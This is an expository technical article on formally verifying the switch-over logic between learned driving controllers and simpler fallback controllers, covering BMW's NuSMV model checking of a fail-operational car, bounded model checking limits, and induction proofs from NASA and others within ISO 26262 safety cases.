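# Formal verification of switch-over logic as evidence in AI safety cases under standards modelled on ISO 26262

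## Safety cases, functional safety and switch-over designs

Some automated vehicles and machines have two controllers. A learned component, the AI controller, drives most of the time, and a much simpler fallback controller can stop the vehicle or otherwise keep it out of harm. A small piece of deterministic software, the switch-over logic, selects which one is in control. Engineers can prove properties of this logic because it is small, whereas they can rarely prove anything useful about how the AI controller will behave on an open road. Car makers, including BMW, have used such proofs as evidence under ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles.

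### Claims, arguments and evidence

A proof of this kind counts only as part of a larger argument called a safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Safety Case*, defines this as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The practice grew out of industrial disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, which led to calls for an explicit argument that such systems were safe. Many other industries have since adopted safety cases.

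A safety case makes claims about a system, offers evidence, and connects the two by argument. For a driverless shuttle on a fenced site, a very small one might run:

- Claim: at speeds up to 20 km/h on its fenced route, the shuttle will not hit a stationary obstacle.
- Argument: when an obstacle appears ahead, control passes to the fallback controller while there is still room to stop, and the fallback controller stops the shuttle.
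- Evidence: a proof about the switch-over logic, track tests of the brakes, and measurements of how reliably the sensors detect obstacles.

The claim names a speed and a route because that makes it stronger. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guide to drawing such arguments as diagrams, rates a claim tied to a particular way of operating the system above a bare "System X is acceptably safe". It also places formal proof in the top class of argument, above statistical estimates and independent review, and indirect support such as staff competence at the bottom.

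A proof is therefore highly regarded. But the UK Ministry of Defence warns that a poorly applied diagram can give "an unrealistic impression of rigour", and that reviewers find it harder to notice what an argument leaves out than to check what it contains. In the shuttle's case, a reviewer might well spend a week on the proof and an hour on the sensor measurements. Yet if the sensors miss the obstacle, control never passes to the fallback controller and the shuttle hits the obstacle, even though the proof is correct.

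### ISO 26262 in outline

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial control and protection systems, to the electrical and electronic systems of mass-produced road vehicles. It defines functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions in those systems.

The work begins with a hazard analysis. As ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) explains, engineers identify the hazardous events a malfunction could cause and rate each one for severity, probability of exposure, and controllability, meaning whether the people involved can still act to avert the harm. The ratings yield an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent). Events below the scale get the label QM, for quality management, instead of an ASIL. Every event with an ASIL gets at least one safety goal, from which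 engineers work down to hardware and software requirements.

ISO illustrates the steps with an airbag. One hazard is that the airbag deploys when it shouldn't, so the safety goal is that it deploys only in a crash that calls for it. To meet this goal, a design can use two independent accelerometers facing different ways and two independent firing circuits, with the airbag deploying only if both circuits close.

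An ASIL mainly sets the requirements developers must meet to avoid systematic faults, which come from mistakes in design or specification. IEC 61508, by contrast, states its integrity levels in terms of probability. ISO 26262 does have numerical targets for random hardware failures, but software doesn't wear out or break at random, and the standard classes all software faults as systematic. An ASIL D grade for switch-over logic therefore describes how rigorously a company developed the logic, and can't be used to infer how often it will fail.

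Switch-over logic must not only pick the right controller but pick it soon enough for the system to reach a safe state within the fault-tolerant time interval, the time after a fault before harm can follow. If a steering fault would carry a car out of its lane in 400 milliseconds, the system has to detect the fault, change controllers and steer back within that time.

### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

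ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe", according to its companion standard, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), and this assumption matters a good deal for AI. ISO 26262 deals with faults that make a system deviate from what its designers intended, while ISO 21448 covers cases where a system does harm although nothing in it has broken.

One of ISO's examples is a car on a highway whose automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The camera and processor work, and the software runs as the developers wrote it, but it isn't good enough at telling that sign from a car in those circumstances. This is a functional insufficiency, and the circumstances that set it off are its triggering condition. If the same car braked just as hard because a damaged memory cell had corrupted the command to the brakes, that would be a malfunction, which ISO 26262 covers.

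The line between functional insufficiencies and systematic faults is less sharp than the two separate standards suggest. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could count as a systematic fault, but justifies the separate standard by the different remedies. For functional insufficiencies, engineers search for triggering conditions, test the vehicle in many scenarios, and keep monitoring it once customers are driving it. Most of the worry about AI fairly clearly concerns functional insufficiencies. The introduction to ISO 21448 singles out machine learning, and the standard lists the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms within its scope. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, likewise describe ISO 26262 as fault-oriented, and note that a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, tailors both standards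 to AI components.

The distinction matters in practice for a switch-over design. A monitor that looks for missing signals and crashed processors will catch malfunctions, but it will not react when a detector that has no fault misses a pedestrian.

### The parts of a switch-over design

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) is a tutorial on these designs under the name "run time assurance". The designs have four parts besides the vehicle itself. The AI controller proposes the next action. The fallback controller continuously computes a safe response to the present situation. The monitor checks the vehicle and the AI controller's output for a coming violation of a safety boundary. The switch-over logic uses the other parts' outputs to decide which controller's command reaches the brakes and steering.

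The boundary has to come before the point of collision. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. A car at distance *d* from the wall, moving at speed *v* and able to brake with deceleration *a*, can stop in time only if *v*² ≤ 2*ad*. The states that satisfy this inequality make up the recoverable region, from which the fallback controller can still keep the car safe, and the switch has to happen before the car leaves it. For the shuttle at 20 km/h, with brakes that decelerate it at 4 metres per second squared, the boundary is just under four metres from the obstacle, plus the distance the shuttle covers while the monitor and the logic run.

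This scheme does not depend on the type of main controller, which can even be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues open with this episode because builders of autonomous systems want the same protection against an AI controller.

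### Where the design came from

The switch-over idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Its original purpose, which had little to do with AI, was to let factories and defence systems upgrade software while it was running. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. The usual protection, running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote, doesn't help, because the vote overrides an upgrade made to only a minority of the copies, and once a majority are upgraded, a bug in the new version can take over the system.

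Simplex lets the new software run the process while a trusted safety controller stands by to take over. Sha and his colleagues demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited audience members to rewrite the control software as it ran and insert any bugs they liked. According to Sha and colleagues, the changes could improve control of the pendulum but not worsen it.

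Sha later gave the principle a slogan, "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of the first and gains the features of the second. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with sorting. In his example, engineers have verified a slow sorting program and have a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list through an interface that stops it from adding, deleting or altering items. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails, or the fast program overruns its time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would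 be even if a human replaced it.

Sorting is an easy case because a program can check conclusively whether a list is in order. In physical control there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha instead proposes a weaker test, which rejects a command if carrying it out might take the system outside its margin of stability. His example is the Boeing 777, whose newer and more complex control software is supposed to stay within the flight envelope of a second controller, which uses control laws from the older 747 with more than 25 years of service behind them. Unlike the check on a sorted list, this test depends on a model of how the aircraft responds and on sensor readings of its current state, and either can be wrong. The difference is greater for road vehicles, because the monitor may also have to know where the pedestrians are.

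### Why it appeals to builders of AI systems

Switch-over designs are attractive because the part engineers must trust can stay small while the AI controller grows. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change the main controller. This saves a lot of work for a company that retrains its driving model every few weeks. The same tutorial observes that proving a neural network safe directly is often infeasible.

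Designs like this are in use today. Salako and Muhammad describe an architecture in which a machine-learning channel uses camera, radar and map data to propose a manoeuvre, a second channel checks the proposal, and a selector approves it, rejects it or hands over to a minimal-risk fallback. NVIDIA pairs a learned driving stack with a conventional one.

Hobbs and colleagues themselves caution that the mechanism should add to confidence in safety, not replace the need for some confidence in the main controller. The word "small" also describes the switch-over logic better than the monitor. The monitor that Salako and Muhammad analyse is a classifier, which can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. A few lines of verified logic may therefore depend on a component that is nearly as hard to assure as the AI controller.

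### Model checking and theorem proving

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematics to show that a model or program satisfies a precisely stated property. In model checking, engineers describe the switch-over logic as a machine with a finite number of states, which record which controller is active, which warnings are on and how far a timer has run. They then state a property, for example that the AI controller is never active two cycles after a warning. A tool explores every state the machine can reach and either confirms the property or prints a sequence of steps that breaks it, which helps engineers debug the logic. The number of states can grow too large to search, since twenty on-off variables already allow about a million combinations and each further variable doubles the number. Bounded model checking keeps the search manageable by exploring only a fixed number of steps,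 so it can miss a violation that takes more steps to reach.

In theorem proving, someone writes the premises and the property as formulas and constructs a proof, and a program called a proof assistant checks that every step follows from the ones before it. Because the proof uses symbols, it can cover infinitely many cases at once. The braking inequality above holds for every speed and every distance, which no tool could establish by trying them one at a time. Theorem proving has traditionally required a lot of expert labour. Crenshaw did some model checking and some theorem proving for Simplex. She modelled it in a language called Maude, where she could model-check it, and separately in higher-order logic, the kind of language that proof assistants work with.

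Machine checking verifies a proof's reasoning but not its premises. Long proofs written by hand contain gaps and slips that tired reviewers can miss. A machine check removes almost all of these errors, though the reader must still trust the checking program, which many other people have usually tested. If an engineer models the brakes as delivering 4 metres per second squared, but they deliver only 2 on wet leaves, the computer will still accept the proof.

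Sha saw early that a correct decision rule would not be enough. According to Sha, engineers also have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault in the assumed fault model. These checks cover only the trusted part of the design and the computer it runs on. The claim in the shuttle's safety case is about the vehicle and the things in its path, and whether it hits them depends mostly on the sensors, the brakes, the site and the AI controller. An assessor therefore has to decide how much a proof about the switch-over logic supports that claim, and what other evidence is needed.

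## How a BMW switch-over logic was model-checked

Engineers at BMW and researchers at the University of Stuttgart have model-checked the switch-over logic of a highly automated car that BMW was already testing on roads. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2020) presents the result as evidence for a safety case under ISO 26262. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (Fritzsch, Schmid and Wagner, 2020) describes the modelling and the computing behind it. Schmid's German-language doctoral thesis, *Sicherheitsanalysen von Fail-Operational-Systemen für einen Nachweis nach ISO 26262* (2021), adds details missing from both papers.

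The car lets its driver look away from the road for long stretches, for example on a motorway. In simpler assistance systems, software that detects a fault can switch itself off because the driver is watching and can take over at once. This car's driver might not be watching, so the system has to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps steering and braking after a failure.

### Two channels and seven state machines

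BMW gave the car two channels, each able to drive it. The nominal channel has sensors, a driving-strategy unit that plans the car's path, a vehicle-control unit that turns the plan into commands, and its own brakes, steering and drive unit. The fallback channel has sensors, a single unit for both strategy and control, and a second set of brakes and steering. It needs no drive unit, because losing engine power is safe as long as the car can still steer and brake.

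There is no central switch between the channels. The switch-over logic consists of seven small state machines, each on its own control unit. Four belong to the nominal channel (driving strategy, vehicle control, brakes and steering) and three to the fallback channel. Each machine sends its state to others over communication buses, the car's shared data lines, and changes its own state according to what it receives. Between them they put the car into one of four operating modes:

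- Nominal operation: the nominal channel drives and the fallback channel stands ready.
- Fallback mode 1: the nominal channel goes on driving after something in the fallback channel has failed.
- Fallback mode 2: the fallback channel's control unit drives, but through the primary brakes and steering, which have a greater range of functions.
- Fallback mode 3: the fallback channel drives with its own brakes and steering.

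After a failure, the car asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond in time, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre such as braking.

Spreading the logic over seven units makes it harder to check than a single switch. Their state machines have about thirty states in total, which gives more than six thousand combinations, and two machines can briefly act on different information about a third machine.

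### The six safety goals

Schmid and colleagues started from six safety goals, which they took as given from an earlier hazard analysis.

| | Safety goal | ASIL | Fault-tolerant time interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated driving must not activate unless the components signal that they are ready. | B | 0 ms |
| 2 | Automated driving must not deactivate falsely. | D | 0 ms |
| 3 | The car must not collide by leaving its trajectory in nominal operation. | D | 0 ms |
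| 4 | After a failure, the switch-over logic must activate a working fallback. | D | 200 ms |
| 5 | The car must slow down after a switch-over. | B | 200 ms |
| 6 | The car must not collide by leaving its trajectory in fallback operation. | B | 0 ms |

Goal 4 is the main one for the switch-over logic. It has the most stringent grade and allows 200 milliseconds in total to shut down the failed channel and activate the other. At 130 km/h, a car travels about seven metres in that time.

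Driving in fallback mode gets only ASIL B because the car slows down after a switch-over, which limits the harm a collision could do. In his thesis, which lists nine goals, Schmid grades the deceleration itself ASIL D because ISO 26262 allows the lower grade for the fallback only if the deceleration meets the original, higher grade. His grading seems sounder, since ASIL B is acceptable for the fallback only if the car does slow down.

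The team checked properties from goals 1, 2 and 4, which concern activation, deactivation and switch-over. The other three goals depend on how the car moves, and the model contains no speeds, roads or obstacles.

### One state machine

The team wrote its model for NuSMV, an open-source model checker. One step of the model stands for 10 ms, the length of a processing cycle in the car. Slightly simplified, the machine on the driving-strategy unit follows these rules at every step:

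| Present state | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Init | The unit reports no functional failure. | Ready |
| Ready | A request to activate arrives, and the vehicle-control units of both channels are Ready. | Active |
| Ready | The unit reports a functional failure. | Failure |
| Active | The request to activate ends. | Ready |
| Active | The unit reports a functional failure, or the nominal channel's vehicle control, brakes or steering are in Failure. | Failure |
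| Failure | The functional failure has cleared. | Init |

If no condition holds, the state does not change. The fifth rule shuts down the whole nominal channel when any part of it fails, which activates the machines on the fallback channel. After a failure clears, the machine returns to Init and cannot resume driving directly.

The model represents hardware failures as missing messages, because a control unit that crashes or loses power sends nothing. A single missing message could be a passing glitch, so the other units keep using the last state they received for three cycles (30 ms) before treating the sender as failed. Engineers call this debouncing. The model also treats a corrupted message as missing, because built-in checks let the receiver detect and discard it.

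### Two properties in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every step", and G with a range in brackets means "at every step within this range". In slightly tidied notation, the switch-over property for the nominal channel is:

```
G ( (DS1 = Failure or VC1 = Failure or confirmed nominal failure)
      -> G[T-5, T+5] FB2 )
```

DS1 and VC1 are the machines for driving strategy and vehicle control, FB2 is fallback mode 2, and T is the fault-tolerant time interval. A failure is confirmed once it has lasted three debouncing cycles, or 30 ms. Whenever driving strategy or vehicle control fails, or another failure on the nominal channel is confirmed, fallback mode 2 must be active from five steps before the end of the interval until five steps after it. With an interval of 200 ms, or twenty steps, that window runs from 150 to 250 ms.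 Requiring the mode to stay active for the whole window rules out logic that only passes through it to another mode.

This formula measures time from when the state machines register the failure, which is later than the fault itself. If a unit falls silent, debouncing delays registration by 30 ms. The fallback must be active 150 ms after that, so the total stays below 200 ms. But if the diagnostic software on the driving-strategy unit needs half a second to detect that the unit's output is wrong, the formula doesn't count that half second.

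The second property forbids two modes at once:

```
G ( not (NO and FB1) and not (NO and FB2) and not (FB1 and FB2) )
```

NO is nominal operation. The property requires that no two of these modes are active at the same step. It allows a step with no active mode, which Schmid explains is deliberate because this happens during a handover and after a total failure. Both the paper and the thesis print the last pair as "FB1 and FB1", which is evidently a misprint because it would rule out fallback mode 1 altogether.

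Another rule forbids the logic from returning to a channel it has abandoned, because only the diagnosis after a restart can show that the channel is sound again. Read literally, the formula Schmid and colleagues print for this rule only prevents two modes from being active at the same time. Fritzsch and colleagues give a stronger formula, which prevents two modes from both occurring in the same drive, even at different times. NuSMV took far too long to check this formula as first written, so they added variables to the model that record whether a mode has ever been active.

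Mistakes in the properties are easy to make, and writing the properties took the team more effort than writing the model. According to Schmid, several of the violations that NuSMV reported came from badly worded requirements rather than errors in the logic. To test the properties, the team negated the required outcome in a sample of cases and confirmed that NuSMV then reported a violation, which it would not do for a property that can never fail.

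### Searching seventy steps

The model has about 6 × 10⁴⁰ states, by Schmid's count, once failures, timers and messages are included. When Fritzsch and colleagues used NuSMV's standard exhaustive search, it ran out of memory on some failure combinations, and on others it was still running when they stopped it after several hours. They then turned to bounded model checking.

Bounded model checking turns the search into one large logical formula. Let *s*₀ be the state at the start, *s*₁ the state one step later, and so on up to *s*ₖ. For a bound of *k* steps, the tool writes out:

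*Init*(*s*₀) and *Step*(*s*₀, *s*₁) and … and *Step*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *s*ₖ) and *Violation*(*s*₀, …, *s*ₖ)

The first part requires *s*₀ to be a permitted starting state. The middle parts require each state to follow from the previous one under the model's rules, and the last requires the sequence to violate the property. A program called a satisfiability solver then looks for values that make the whole formula true. Any values it finds describe each step of a faulty sequence. If it shows that there are none, no violation exists within *k* steps.

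Whether the solver finds an error can depend on the bound *k*. Suppose that a control unit falls silent at step 1, the other machines confirm the failure at step 4, and the fallback should be active by step 8, but a programming error prevents this. The solver finds the error with *k* = 8 but not with *k* = 6, because the deadline hasn't passed by step 6.

The team set its bound at 70 steps. The model needs 15 steps to start up and reach nominal operation. According to Schmid, it then needs a few steps in which the first failure can appear, one fault-tolerant time interval in which the second can appear, and enough time for the logic to finish switching and settle. With the interval at 20 steps, the total is a little over 60.

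Seventy steps are only 0.7 seconds of driving. The argument that this is enough depends on the machines staying in the same states after start-up, and after each switch-over, until something new happens. They should then be in the same states when a failure occurs an hour into a journey as when one occurs in the first second. This argument about the model is reasonable for a logic with so little memory, but the solver does not check it.

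### Failure combinations and run times

Fritzsch and colleagues modelled 42 failure states, covering control units, power supplies, whole buses and individual connections. Each failure could begin at any step of the permitted period and last for any time, and two failures could overlap or not. The right operating mode can depend on which failure came first, so a matrix listed the mode that the logic should reach for each single failure and each ordered pair. For each entry, a control program built a version of the model, attached the relevant properties, and started one copy of NuSMV per property.

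Schmid and colleagues report a different set-up from the same project, with a larger matrix and a much smaller computer. Schmid's thesis describes yet another set-up.

| | Fritzsch and colleagues | Schmid and colleagues | Schmid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single failures | 42 | 48 | 42 |
| Double failures | 1,764 | 2,256 | 1,722 |
| Computer | 40 cores, 256 GB of memory | 4 cores, 8 GB | 6 cores, 16 GB |
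| Run time | About 30 hours in all | 3.5 hours for single failures, 7 days for double failures | About 2 days in all |

The first column adds up to 1,806 runs. Its count of double failures is 42 × 42, which includes each failure paired with itself, while the other two columns exclude those pairs (48 × 47 and 42 × 41). The bound of 70 steps comes from the set-up in the first column, where checking a single property usually took three to ten minutes. A week on an ordinary office computer is acceptable for a safety case but too slow for developers who want an answer after every change. Schmid concedes that even the two-day version is too slow for them.

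### The fault that the search found

The search found one real fault in the logic. Schmid and colleagues describe it as a theoretical case in which two operating modes become active at once because of precise timing while a communication bus is recovering.

In the sequence Schmid describes, communication between the two channels breaks down and returns just as the request to activate automated driving goes to the nominal channel. The fallback channel reads the nominal channel's state from just before the activation, so it also goes to Active, and both channels are then active. Schmid judged this unlikely to happen on the road, but the developers corrected the software.

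Schmid and colleagues say that other analyses would have overlooked failures like this one. They did not test this by running another analysis, but the claim is easy to believe. The industry usually uses failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the consequences by hand. This method covers single failures and the state the system settles into afterwards, whereas this fault exists only for a moment in the middle of a sequence. Road testing would probably have missed it too, since a bus would have to recover just as someone switched automated driving on. The fault also did not involve switching to the fallback after a failure, where most reviewers would have looked hardest.

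### What the study established

The team showed that, in the model, the logic reaches the specified mode in time after every modelled single failure and every modelled pair of failures. They also showed that no sequence within the bound breaks the other properties, except the one that led to the correction. These results do not amount to a proof that BMW's switch-over logic is safe. The team did not check combinations of three or more independent failures, which ISO 26262 generally lets developers leave out.

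The specified mode is sometimes a shutdown. If the primary steering fails and the fallback channel then loses power, the matrix entry is "inactive", and the check confirms that every state machine shuts down as specified. This is dangerous at motorway speed if the driver is reading. The model contains no probabilities, so the safety case has to show separately that such pairs of failures are rare enough.

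The result is also about a model, which the team built from BMW's functional specifications and not from the program code. The team linked the model to the real car by comparing the matrix with simulations and with tests of the code, some of which ran on the car's own control units. Fritzsch and colleagues, like Schmid, say that model checking complements such tests and cannot replace them. The project also qualified its tools and went through an independent review, as ISO 26262 requires.

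### The limits of the model

In the model, all seven state machines compute their next state at the same instant, whereas the car's control units run on their own clocks and their messages interleave. Fritzsch and colleagues acknowledge that the check could therefore miss faults that depend on the order in which units run. They tried an older NuSMV option for unsynchronised processes, but it let a unit pause for any length of time and produced many violations that could not occur in the car. They wanted units to be a step or so out of phase, but building this into the model would have multiplied the run time, so they put it off.

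Schmid and colleagues reply that failures in the model can begin at any step and last for any time, which produces much of the same variety, and Schmid adds that experts judged the approximation good enough. This answers the objection only partly, because varying when a failure begins does not vary the order in which healthy units run. The one fault that turned up involved a unit acting on slightly outdated information, and other faults of that kind may well depend on timing differences too small for the model to represent.

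Schmid's thesis contains some evidence that timing matters. In a follow-up study, he modelled the surrounding software, which had 35 components on 15 control units, and let message delays vary between a minimum and a maximum. When he doubled the maximum delays, he found sequences in which an error spread from the nominal channel to the fallback channel before the logic could switch over. Sending switching signals earlier and giving the fallback channel longer diagnosis times removed the problem in every sequence he analysed. Some of these searches took days, and he concluded that verifying the whole network would take a great deal of time and computing power.

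The bound on the number of steps is a second limit, and Fritzsch and colleagues accept that it may make the result unsound. In principle, a deep enough search would miss no reachable state, but computing the required depth is very hard, so the team used an estimate and suggested much higher bounds for future work. A search covering 0.7 seconds would miss any slow change in the real logic, such as a counter that overflows after an hour.

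The model also simplifies the buses by representing them all as a single module, which passes on each machine's state after a one-step delay and applies the debouncing rule. It leaves out how a particular bus schedules its messages and the possibility that a control unit with a critical fault fails to shut down and keeps sending plausible messages. Schmid notes that the analysis relies on the safety mechanisms inside each component, and that a fault in one of those mechanisms would undermine the results without showing up in them.

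### The failure signal as a premise

For an AI controller, the most important entry in the table of rules is "the unit reports a functional failure". The switch-over logic can detect a crashed processor because it stops sending signals, but it learns of a functional failure in the driving-strategy unit only if other software on that unit detects the failure and sends a signal. Schmid and colleagues class this as an external signal and leave verification of its trigger to a separate analysis of the software. The model represents the signal as a true-or-false variable, and NuSMV tries the different moments at which it could become true. The result therefore covers a report that arrives at an awkward time, but not one that never arrives.

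In the follow-up study, Schmid explicitly assumes that functions report their relevant failures to the state machines. He leaves out signals falsely marked as valid, because the individual components have to prevent those. Ordinary diagnostics can support the assumption for malfunctions. However, a functional insufficiency in a learned driving strategy may raise no signal, and in the model the strategy's state machine then stays in Active.

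The safety goals have the same gap. Goals 3 and 6 forbid a collision caused by leaving the trajectory, so they depend on the trajectory itself being safe. If the driving-strategy unit plans a path into a stationary lorry and the car follows it exactly, the car violates none of the six goals and nothing triggers the switch-over logic.

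## Proving a switch-over safe when the AI controller's behaviour is unknown

BMW's switch-over logic waits for failure signals. Another kind needs no such signals because it switches based on the vehicle's position and speed. It gives control to the fallback controller before the vehicle can leave the recoverable region, where the fallback can still prevent a collision. For this design, engineers can prove a much stronger theorem, that within the model the vehicle never collides, whatever commands the AI controller gives.

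### The induction

Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025), in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, require that the recoverable region contains no unsafe state and that a vehicle that starts inside it never leaves it while the fallback is in control.

The vehicle has to start in the recoverable region. From then on, the logic makes the same decision at every control cycle:

- If every command the AI controller could give in the next cycle would keep the vehicle in the region, the AI controller stays in charge.
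- Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

The vehicle ends the cycle in the region whether the AI controller stays in charge or the fallback takes over, because the logic has already ruled out any AI command that could take it outside, and the fallback never leaves the region. So a vehicle that begins one cycle in the region also begins the next one there and, by induction, every cycle after that. This argument has no time limit, whereas BMW's search covered seventy steps.

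The argument holds however the AI controller produces its commands, whether it is a well-trained network, a badly trained one or a random number generator. But the argument needs a limit on what a command can do in one cycle, such as the car's maximum acceleration. Without that limit, the logic could never safely leave the AI controller in charge.

### A car approaching a stationary obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The logic runs every 0.2 seconds, the AI controller can accelerate the car by at most 3 m/s², and the fallback brakes at 6 m/s². At this speed the fallback needs 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop, so the recoverable region ends 33.3 metres from the obstacle.

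The logic can't wait until the car gets there, because the AI controller might spend the next cycle accelerating. In the worst case, the car covers 4.06 metres in that cycle and reaches 20.6 m/s, from which the fallback needs another 35.36 metres to stop. The logic therefore has to switch at about 39.4 metres. In general, the switching distance is:

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b*

In this formula, *v* is the speed, *ρ* the length of the cycle, *a* the greatest acceleration and *b* the fallback's braking rate. The formula comes from responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a method for setting driving rules and proving that a car that obeys them won't cause a collision. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) uses a version for following another car, which subtracts the distance the car in front would cover in an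 emergency stop.

If the car is 45 metres away when a cycle begins, the AI controller stays in charge, since 45 is more than 39.4. If the car then accelerates as hard as it can, the next cycle begins at 40.9 metres and 20.6 m/s. At that speed the formula gives 41.6 metres, so the fallback takes over, brakes for 35.4 metres and stops with about 5.6 metres to spare.

The logic can switch later if it has access to the AI controller's proposed command, as in the design by Maderbacher and colleagues, because it then needs to check only that command. If the proposed command is to hold speed, the switching distance falls from 39.4 to 37.3 metres.

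So far the example has treated the measured gap as exact. If the sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the logic must add 2 metres and switch at 41.4 metres. Now suppose the sensor overstates the gap by 5 metres. The logic may leave the AI controller in charge when the measured gap is just over 41.4 metres but the true gap is only 36.4 metres. After one more cycle of hard acceleration, the car is 32.4 metres from the obstacle and needs 35.4 metres to stop. It is 3 metres short, so it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 6 × 3) = 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

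This crash does not invalidate the proof, because the proof applies to cars whose sensors are accurate to within 2 metres and this car's sensor was less accurate than that.

### NASA's general rule

Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center have used the proof assistant PVS to prove the induction as a general rule that engineers can apply to particular vehicles (Slagel, White and colleagues, *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*). They stated the rule in differential dynamic logic, which describes a system as a hybrid program that mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations for physical motion. The statement [*α*]*S* means that the property *S* holds after every possible run of the program *α*. Because a differential equation can run for any length of time, the statement also covers the moments during the motion.

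In simplified notation, the program for a switch-over design is:

```
( (?M ; AI controller, with M checked at least every τ seconds)
  or
  (?not M ; fallback controller) )*
```

M is the switching condition. The test ?M lets the program continue only if M is true, and the star repeats the whole choice any number of times. To show that this program always preserves a safety property S, an engineer must prove three smaller statements involving another condition, G, which describes states from which the fallback can safely take over.

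- At the start, S is true, and so is either M or G.
- When the AI controller runs from a safe state, with M checked at least every *τ* seconds, S stays true, and G is true whenever M is not.
- When the fallback starts in a state where G is true, S stays true for as long as it runs.

The AI controller appears only in the second statement, and PVS lets engineers leave it almost undefined. In NASA's example, a vehicle starts from rest and must stop short of a wall. Its acceleration under the AI controller is an unspecified function, and the proof assumes only that it is positive and never exceeds a limit *A*. The fallback brakes at the same rate *A*, so it can always stop the vehicle in time if it takes over in the first half of the available distance. The switching condition has to fail before the halfway point, because the vehicle may travel for up to *τ* seconds before the next check.

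Slagel and colleagues discovered the upper limit on *τ* while working on the proof. A practical benefit of the method is that a proof attempt that fails can expose a requirement nobody had written down. The paper's formula for the switching position subtracts a time from a speed, which suggests a factor is missing from the printed version. A safety case should therefore cite the PVS files, which the computer has checked and NASA has made public, rather than copy the formula.

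In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, the same group (Slagel, White and colleagues) applied the rule to drones. In the examples, one drone follows another, one avoids oncoming traffic, and one has to stay inside a circular airspace. The AI controller is again a black box, but its behaviour has known limits. In the circular airspace, for instance, it can fly the drone only up to a known maximum speed in each direction. The AI controller flies the drone in an inner circle, and once the drone strays into the surrounding ring, the fallback turns it round and flies it back towards the centre. The ring must be at least as wide as the distance the drone can cover between two checks plus the diameter of its widest turn.

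These examples also let the AI controller regain control, which the first paper left unspecified. A separate rule shows that some run of the fallback leads back to the AI controller, but not that every run does. This hardly matters for safety, though an operator would want to know whether a drone might stay in fallback mode until its battery runs out.

### Two fallbacks for road traffic

On a road, a proof also has to make assumptions about other drivers. Eberhart and colleagues address this with two fallbacks that rely on different assumptions. In their scenario, a car must cross two lanes to the hard shoulder and stop at a particular point, with three other vehicles nearby. The first fallback gets the car there without a collision as long as the other vehicles hold their speed. If one of them speeds up or brakes, the second takes over. It gives up on the stopping point and only keeps a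 safe distance from the vehicles ahead.

Each result has the form *A*: [*P*] *α* [*Q*]: *G*. If *P* is true initially and *A* stays true throughout, then the program *α* finishes with *Q* true and keeps *G* true the whole time. Two such statements were proved for the whole design. If the other vehicles hold their speed, the car avoids a collision and can finish only at the stopping point. If they don't, it still avoids a collision. This notation is useful for a safety case because an assessor can read the assumptions directly from *A* and ask for evidence of each.

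A general lemma covers an AI controller about which nothing is known. It requires that, when the condition for leaving the AI controller in charge first fails, the car has not collided and is in a state from which the fallback's guarantee applies. To use the lemma in the lane-change scenario, Eberhart and colleagues also had to assume that the AI controller can't skip a lane. This assumption is hardly controversial for a car, but it means the proof still relies on some physical limits on an "unknown" controller.

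The guarantee for changing speeds also assumes that no other vehicle runs into the car from behind, on the grounds that the car would not be responsible. That may be a fair way to allocate blame, but a safety case that claims the car will have no collisions can't rely on the assumption without further evidence. A collision from behind is most likely when the car brakes, and the second fallback works by braking.

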